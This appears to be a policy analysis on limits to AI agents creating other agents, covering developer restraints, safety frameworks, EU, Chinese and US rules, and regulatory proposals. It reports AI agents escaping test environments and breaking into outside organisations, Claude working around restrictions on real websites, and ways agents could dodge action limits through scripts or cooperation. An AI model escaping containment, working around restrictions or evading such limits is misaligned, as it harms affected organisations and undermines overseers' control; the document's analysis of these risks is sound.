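The default nesting limit is one level in Codex, three in Claude Code and five in OpenClaw. If deeper nesting decided which product people bought, these defaults should have converged on the highest number. That they haven't fits the experiments in which a second level of subagents added little or made results worse. The defaults are weak evidence, though, because customers of all three products can change them, and many probably never notice them.

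### Limits that save money

Anthropic tightened its rules on delegation in July, partly to keep small jobs cheap. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026), the company told Claude to start agents only when the user asks for them, and not to treat a request for "thorough" work as a reason to start several. It also told Claude to handle small tasks itself instead of starting another agent to check them.

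The advice to customers is similar. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* discusses when a subagent isn't worth the overhead. The documentation recommends staying in the main conversation for a quick change, for work that needs frequent discussion, and for tasks whose stages share a lot of context. It recommends subagents for work that is self-contained or produces a lot of output nobody needs to see. This means starting with one agent and adding others when there is a specific reason. Vaughan gives Codex users the same advice, writing that "there is no free parallelism here" because every subagent adds the cost of its own model calls.

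Since July 19, Claude has also needed a request from the user to start two of its built-in procedures, one for verifying work and one for reviewing code. The restriction on the verification procedure was still in place in late November. It inconveniences users very little, because they can start the procedure by typing one short command.

Limits of this kind can last even if nobody cares about safety, because they save the customer money and the developer computing power. But if tokens become ten times cheaper, or subagents become much better at their work, that reason weakens and a developer may drop the limit. The safety reason for the ban would grow stronger, because cheaper and more capable agents could run longer and do more harm.

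### Agents that Claude designs for people

These limits all still allow Claude to design agents, which is much closer to what the ban forbids. On July 1, Anthropic removed the form for creating subagents and told users to ask Claude instead, or to edit the files directly. A user can now ask for a subagent that looks for ways to improve code, and Claude writes a file with the subagent's name, instructions, tools and model. In later sessions, Claude can delegate to the subagent whenever a task matches its description.

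A strict version of a narrow ban would forbid Claude from writing that file. A more lenient version might allow it, because the subagent runs only inside a session that somebody has started.

The middle ban would conflict with a recent change to Claude Code's loops, which repeat an instruction while a session stays open. In a session on Anthropic's servers, a loop's timer stops when the session's server environment stops. Since November 6, Claude Code has warned users about this when they create such a loop, and Anthropic added "an offer of a loop that survives". The middle ban would forbid that offer because it proposes a longer-lasting autonomous component.

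In the same release, Anthropic also reduced persistence in loops where Claude decides when to run next. If Claude finished without scheduling another run, Claude Code used to schedule one. Now the loop ends, unless a customer restores the old behavior with a setting. Anthropic seems willing to remove accidental persistence while making it easier to set up persistence deliberately.

### Pauses and disconnected models

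OpenAI and Anthropic adopted larger restraints in 2026, after their models got into real systems during training and testing. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

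It is hard to say how much the September pause delayed development. An 11-day stop can put a developer about 11 days behind, plus the time it takes to restart. If a developer's capability grows by 10% a month, as in the earlier example, an 11-day delay leaves it about 3% less capable than it would have been. The loss may have been smaller, because researchers could analyse old results and prepare new experiments during the pause. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, it moved most of the freed computing power to other models.

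The pause is over, but it led to permanent rules. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. It requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

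Anthropic's restraint was narrower. It reported on October 9, 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Because it did not present the suspension as a permanent rule, this is weaker evidence of a lasting limit than OpenAI's rule on training.

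Both restraints allow agents. The companies continued to develop them but removed one of the things that made them dangerous. An agent can learn to use the web on saved copies of real sites, although it will see fewer surprises there than on live ones. A developer can also test an agent on copies, but may miss behavior that appears only on the real internet.

Customers had little reason to switch to a rival, because the restraints applied to the companies' internal work and not to the agents they sell. If disconnected training produces worse agents, customers will notice only when the next models arrive. A planner under the ban, by contrast, immediately gives a worse answer to anyone who needs an agent. OpenAI's rule is therefore evidence that developers will accept slower or more awkward research, but weaker evidence that they will accept a less capable product.

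Both companies also had their own reasons to act, because another break-in could bring lawsuits, regulation and angry customers. A developer would have less incentive of this kind to keep the ban, since the customer builds the component.

### Clauses about competitors

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out the safeguards a model needs before they develop it further or release it. Some frameworks take into account that rivals may have weaker safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

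OpenAI attached conditions to this. It would first confirm that the situation had arisen, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The wording may change, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules.

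The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained a firmer promise toptause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

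In February 2026, version 3 of the policy dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what others do. Anthropic's reasoning, as reported by Time magazine, was that stopping alone while competitors continued would help nobody. The new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic believes it is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. This is close to the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where only a team with a lead can take safety precautions and still win.

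Competitor clauses also follow from the condition for keeping the ban, because refusing customers prevents less harm once a rival serves them. But these clauses let one careless developer lower the standard for everyone. If three developers all have safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and one cuts its safeguards to 3, the other two could drop to 4 under such clauses and still be more protective than the first.

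OpenAI's last condition gives some protection against this decline. Two developers that each promise to stay above the other can't start it, because neither may go lower first. Only a developer that has made no such promise can start it, and there are many of those, including some that release open-weight models.

A clause like this would be awkward to apply to the ban. A developer with the middle ban could fall back to the narrow ban and still be more protective than a rival with no ban, but a developer with only the narrow ban has no obvious weaker version to adopt. It could let planners recommend agents with a warning, or recommend only agents that have an off switch and an expiry date. Either change would replace the ban with a different policy.

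Later in 2026, OpenAI halted its most important training for 11 days without waiting for any rival to do the same, even though its framework gave it room to relax its requirements and Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone. A visible failure in OpenAI's own systems appears to have mattered more than the text of a policy. This gives some reason to expect developers to accept short restraints after an incident, but less reason to expect them to keep a ban meant to apply before anything has gone wrong.

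### Offers to slow down together

Some people at the leading companies have asked for limits that would also bind their rivals. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In Gan's model, a lab always gains by breaking an agreed pace, and such tools could help deter labs from doing so.

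In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. It would also let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

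The plan also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. This is the part of the plan closest to the ban, because it would temporarily keep an AI system from creating other AI systems. But it would cover only the developer's own research, while the ban would permanently restrict what planners recommend to anyone.

A 90-day wait would put a developer less than 90 days behind, because its researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research 30% faster. Without the wait, the researchers would complete 117 days' worth of work (90 × 1.3), measured at the old speed, in the first 90 days. With the wait, they would complete 90 days' worth and need about 21 more days (27 ÷ 1.3) with the new model to catch up. A 60-day wait would delay them by about 14 days.

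Each new generation of models would bring another delay, so a developer with two generations a year would lose about six weeks a year under the longer wait. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones in early December. At that rate, a rival outside the agreement could close that gap in roughly two years if nothing else changed. If each new model instead doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait delays the developer by 45 days, and the rival catches up in about one year. The wait therefore causes little delay while AI gives only modest help with research, but much more when that help is large, which is also when the wait would matter most for safety.

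David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, often by keeping smaller competitors out. The objection has some force because the head of one leading company proposed the plan, and the heads of others had supported the earlier call for a slowdown.

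Fixed costs are the strongest reason to agree with Sacks. If assessments and outside tests cost $20 million for each model, they add 0.2% to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion a year and 20% to those of one that spends $100 million. The law could exempt developers whose models are far from the frontier, and Amodei's proposals are for frontier labs. But an exemption would not help a small company that is about to reach the frontier, which is the kind of competitor the leaders have most reason to fear.

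The objection works less well against the wait. A small developer without a much stronger model would not have to wait, so the delay would fall mainly on the companies that Sacks accuses of seeking protection. Only the leader would have to wait if "much stronger" means much stronger than every other existing model. But if it means much stronger than the developer's own previous model, a company that is catching up quickly would have to wait too, and its rivals would keep their lead for longer.

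Supporters of the plan can also reply that a rule may benefit the leading companies and still reduce danger. If it prevents a disaster that would hit everyone, the public may be better off even with weaker competition. Sacks's charge is a good reason to examine who would write the exemptions and choose the evaluators, but it doesn't show that the risks are small or that developers would slow down without a law.

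So far, neither the letter nor the plan binds any developer. They show that many people in the industry want a shared limit, as one would expect if each company thinks it would lose too much by holding back alone. Supporters also give up little by endorsing them. A company can sincerely call for a slowdown and continue at full speed while it waits for a law, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that makes the same call but expects no law to pass.

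### Which limits have lasted

The limits still in place seldom stop anyone from finishing a task. A customer who wants a twenty-first subagent can wait for another to finish or raise the limit. A subagent at the maximum depth does the work itself. OpenAI's models can train on material that doesn't require a live connection. In contrast, the cap of 200 stopped long sessions from starting any new subagents, and restoring the ban on nesting could break setups that customers had already built. Anthropic dropped the cap after three weeks and the restored ban after three days.

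Limits that last tend to give much of their benefit to the people or companies they burden. Customers save tokens when Claude doesn't start needless subagents, and OpenAI protects itself from lawsuits when its models can't reach the internet. Limits that mainly benefit the rest of the world haven't lasted as well. Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of its rivals was one of these, and it lasted less than two and a half years.

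By these standards, the narrow ban looks more like the limits that companies dropped, because it would burden customers and, without liability or insurance, bring the developer little of the benefit. The ban still leaves a firm like the one with the product pages another way to do the job, which may help it last where automation is merely convenient. A version that customers could turn off would be much easier to keep, but many who turned it off would be those with the most to gain from agents.

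This comparison rests on very few cases. Only Claude Code has a detailed public record of limits on agents starting other agents, and the larger restraints come from two companies. Most of the changes happened between June and November 2026, so this comparison treats a limit as lasting if it has survived a few months. The surviving limits were also easy to keep, because no developer is known to have lost a significant number of customers over them.

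## What states have restricted and what they have promoted

No national law appears to forbid AI systems from creating agents or automation, or from advising people to create them. The closest rules require a person to oversee certain uses of AI, or require developers to test powerful models. The governments that made these rules are also trying to spread the use of agents in their economies.

### European rules on oversight

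Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits practices such as social scoring and harmful manipulation, but not building agents. Recital 110, an explanatory passage, comes closest to addressing it by listing models copying themselves or training other models among the possible risks of the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers of those models have to evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A developer that meets these requirements may still sell a planner that recommends agents.

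Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit and border control. A person must be able to disregard or override the system's output, or stop the system with a button or similar control. In 2026 the EU postponed this requirement for most of these systems until December 2027. The stop button has the weakness that Armstrong saw in off switches. If a planner recommends a script that rejects job applicants every night, stopping the planner does not stop the script. The Act may not cover the script either if it only follows fixed rules.

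Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. It works like a middle ban for one kind of decision, because it covers simple scripts as well as AI. But a firm may automate the decision if a contract makes that necessary, if another law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. The rule has probably lasted partly because firms with a strong reason to automate can often use an exception.

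The EU also promotes agents. In its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, the European Commission promised support for agents designed for manufacturing, environmental work and pharmaceuticals.

### Whether the AI Act covers a test that goes wrong

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. By the end of August, it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other developers for information, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one question was whether models run in environments they can't escape.

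The Commission is now preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

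The Act is difficult to apply here because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office, which enforces these rules, would not act against testing itself. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes both positions and adds that the Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

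Under the official's reading, a developer's liability depends partly on luck. If two developers ran the same careless test, only the one whose agent happened to reach a company with European customers would be liable. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could instead treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That approach would penalize the carelessness itself, but it is harder to reconcile with the exclusion.

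Other lawyers read the Act more broadly than Scannell does. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company uses only in-house, and connects this to AI systems that create new versions of themselves. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones. American state laws may be clearer. Huxiu notes that an Illinois law explicitly applies to development, although its main disclosure duties begin when a company deploys a model.

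This dispute matters for the ban because a European version would probably use the same legal structure. It would apply to planners on the market, while a developer's own researchers might still be allowed to use unrestricted ones. That exemption would make the ban easier for developers to comply with but less protective.

### China's targets and export controls

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for an "AI Plus" initiative that called for adoption of applications such as agents and new kinds of smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Under the narrow ban, Chinese planners could not recommend one of the technologies the government wants firms to adopt.

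The government is more cautious about its own offices. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that authorities had warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing the agent software OpenClaw on office computers for security reasons. An agent with access to an official's files can leak or delete them. That month, a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies for businesses that build on OpenClaw. The two policies are compatible because a leak from a ministry harms the state directly, while a private firm bears most of the harm from its own agents.

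On October 16, 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve agents. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that developers have already published in papers or released as open source. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

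Unlike the ban, these controls limit which foreigners can obtain a technology and leave firms in China free to use it, so they could protect a Chinese lead in agents. A foreign firm could also keep asking for advice through a Chinese planner's website, and the draft as reported would not stop the planner from recommending an agent.

### American guardrails and the Pentagon

President Trump's position changed several times in autumn 2026. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. That month he also brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation. By early November he did not mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks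 can be managed*. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

The remark about China resembles the developer's condition for keeping the ban, except that it concerns national position rather than revenue. A president who applied it consistently would reject any version of the ban that put the country at a large competitive disadvantage, but might accept one that also bound China. Trump's later remark makes even that acceptance doubtful, since a ban on a whole class of advice is robust regulation by most standards.

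American defense policy restricts autonomous weapons but does not forbid them. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets on their own, before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in an urgent military need, so the Pentagon can drop them when competition is most intense.

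The US Defense Department is meanwhile promoting AI agents. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy included one project on agents for battle management and another on agents for office work. Hegseth also told officials to write contracts that allow any lawful use of the AI they buy.

That demand led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in a statement on February 26, 2026, that today's models are not reliable enough for such weapons, but accepted that the weapons might one day be critical for national defense. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which can also lose it business with military contractors, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

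The dispute was about what an agent or weapon may do, not about whether a planner may propose one. It shows that a state can make a developer's limits do far more competitive harm than the loss of ordinary customers would. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, so the government had another supplier. But OpenAI said that its agreement contained similar limits. The Pentagon may therefore have objected less to the limits than to a company having final authority over them. If so, it would tolerate a ban set by law more readily than one set by a supplier.

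A legal ban would almost certainly exempt the armed forces. Even the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. An exemption would make the ban easier for governments to accept, but they would keep autonomous components in the field where states compete hardest and mistakes can kill people.

### Proposals that come close to the ban

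*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit on what agents may do with code. It ranks systems by how much a model controls. At the lowest level, a program only displays the model's output. At successive levels above that, the model chooses which branch of a program to run, which tool to use, and whether to take another step. At the highest level, which the paper calls full autonomy, the model writes and runs new code beyond limits that people have set.

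They argue that developers of the lower levels decide which code a system can reach, so they can block dangerous actions in advance. An agent that writes its own code can create unforeseen security holes and may get around the controls on it. They also cite a false alarm from 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and it took people comparing several warning systems to discover the error.

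A planner would be at the lowest level of this ranking because it only displays a plan, even if the plan describes a fully autonomous agent. The proposal would stop people from building that agent, but it would allow the monitoring agent in the product-pages example if the agent used fixed tools for reading and editing pages. The firm would then avoid the $3,500 a week that the narrow ban costs it. Mitchell and colleagues reply to people who want full autonomy to understand human intelligence or solve global problems, but not to a developer who expects a rival to build such agents anyway.

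*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) instead proposes limiting how many actions an agent can take alone. Existing rules often depend on how much computing power went into training a model, but Osogami points out that an agent can become more capable by thinking longer when people use it. A sequence of thousands of actions may also be harmful even if each action is harmless. Regulators would therefore allow sequences of T actions only after enough evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very little risk. At the limit, the agent would stop or consult a person. Developers would tell the regulator which actions the agent can take, how many it may take alone, and what evidence supports that limit.

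The cost depends on which actions count toward the limit. Suppose the limit is 1,000 actions and the monitoring agent reads 10,000 pages a day. If reading a page counts as an action, the agent has to stop about ten times a day. At ten minutes a stop, a person would spend a little over eight hours a week on it, which costs about $250. Osogami suggests that regulators could count only actions with effects outside the agent. The agent edits about 105 pages a day, so it would then stop about once every two working weeks.

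Osogami anticipates that agents could avoid the limit by sharing a task, so ten cooperating agents that take 1,000 actions each would count as one group with 10,000 actions. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. Scripts are a bigger loophole, because an agent needs only one action to schedule a script that can run every night for years without adding to the count. Armstrong saw the same weakness in limits on an AI's computer cycles.

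Osogami writes that the rule would intentionally slow the growth of autonomy. Legal penalties for developers who broke the rule would address competition between companies under the same regulator, but they would not help a state whose rivals have no such rule.

Tom Davenport's *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (September 2026) proposes outlawing large swarms of agents. A limit on numbers would still allow the firm's single monitoring agent, and probably a team of five. It would matter more for a project like Anthropic's 45-agent security search. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a swarm, since a thousand agents may belong to one project or to a thousand unrelated customers.

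The last proposal comes from scientists in China and the West. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and others agreed on several red lines. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, including by creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. To address competition, the scientists proposed international coordination, citing the scientific and diplomatic contacts that helped prevent nuclear war.

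A planner that recommends a copy of itself would not cross this line, because people would have to approve the plan and build the copy. The ban is therefore stricter, and it also covers agents much weaker than the planner.

| Proposal | What it limits | Nightly script | Monitoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents that write and run code beyond set limits | Allowed | Allowed with fixed tools |
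| Osogami | Number of actions before a person steps in | Allowed | Allowed with pauses |
| Davenport | Large swarms | Allowed | Allowed |
| Red line of 2024 | Copying or self-improvement without human approval | Allowed | Allowed |
| Narrow ban | Any agent in a plan | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Middle ban | Agents and unattended scripts | Forbidden | Forbidden |

All four proposals would therefore let the firm have the component that even the narrow ban forbids. They would hurt the firm's competitiveness less because they target the agents most likely to cause a catastrophe and leave ordinary automation alone. But they depend on someone noticing when an ordinary agent becomes dangerous.

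### The November declarations

On November 9, 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom among the governments, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering risks from growing autonomy and loss of control. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings and work on faster warnings about incidents. Developers commit to supporting outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to building mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use.

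The commitment on shutdown covers only model operations within the developer's control. If a customer follows a planner's advice and builds an agent on an open-weight model, the planner's developer cannot switch that agent off. The signatories acknowledge the risk of people removing safeguards from open models, but they set no rule about it and also want to preserve the benefits of such models. The declaration also has no deadlines or common risk limits. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

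An earlier declaration had wider support. On September 21 the office of Finland's president published a call to keep the most advanced AI under human control, and the leaders of more than 20 countries joined it. They asked for safety tests before deployment and proposed examining an international oversight mechanism, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France, Japan and the United Kingdom did not join the Finnish call but signed in Paris seven weeks later. Germany and Spain joined only the Finnish call, and the United States and China joined neither.

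At a summit in Barbados two weeks after Paris, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. The appeal is not binding. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The summit's statement included a request for more investment in AI in poorer countries, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

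Governments that sign such declarations also build agents. Defra's *Agent swarms* describes how the British environment department tested a group of specialist agents under an orchestrator for work such as policy analysis, with a person approving the results. The department expected the group to produce better analysis than a single agent. Human approval of the output satisfies the principle of human control in both declarations, but the narrow ban would have prevented an AI planner from recommending the project.

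### Alone, jointly or not at all

If a state imposes the ban alone, developers selling planners there don't lose customers to one another, but the state's other firms still lose business to foreign competitors. The firm with the product pages would pay $182,000 a year more than a competitor abroad that can use the monitoring agent, and 10,000 such firms would pay $1.8 billion more in total. These firms would ask for exceptions, and some of their employees would consult foreign planners or open-weight models.

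The EU is the most likely to try a unilateral ban, because it already imposes rules that its rivals lack. But its rule on automated decisions has broad exceptions, and the EU has postponed its requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems. A unilateral ban would probably be limited in a similar way, to a few kinds of decision. States also accept limits that others don't when they would bear the harm themselves, as China did with agents in its offices. A ban on planners recommending agents for ministries, power stations or courts therefore seems possible in many countries.

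In their countries' one relevant joint commitment, the presidents of China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up anything it was known to want, and each had good reason to fear a mistake by the other's machines. The ban would require China to abandon its targets for agents and the United States to restrict one of its most successful industries. Each would also have to trust the other's compliance, which would be hard to check.

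A joint middle or wide ban therefore looks unachievable for now, and a joint narrow ban looks unlikely. The red line against unapproved copying and self-improvement has better prospects, because scientists from both sides have endorsed it and it would hold developers back little while they keep people in charge of their research. It would hold them back more as AI takes over more of that research, so states would find it easiest to agree on the line before they need it.

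A serious accident could change the prospects for the ban. The Commission began using its new powers after agents had broken into outside companies, and Trump went from talking of a "hoax" to talking of guardrails in under two months. But governments tend to regulate the kind of failure they have just seen. The failures of 2026 happened in developers' own tests, so the likely response is stricter containment, which would leave planners free to recommend agents. The case for the ban would be much stronger if a firm built an agent on a planner's advice and that agent did great damage.
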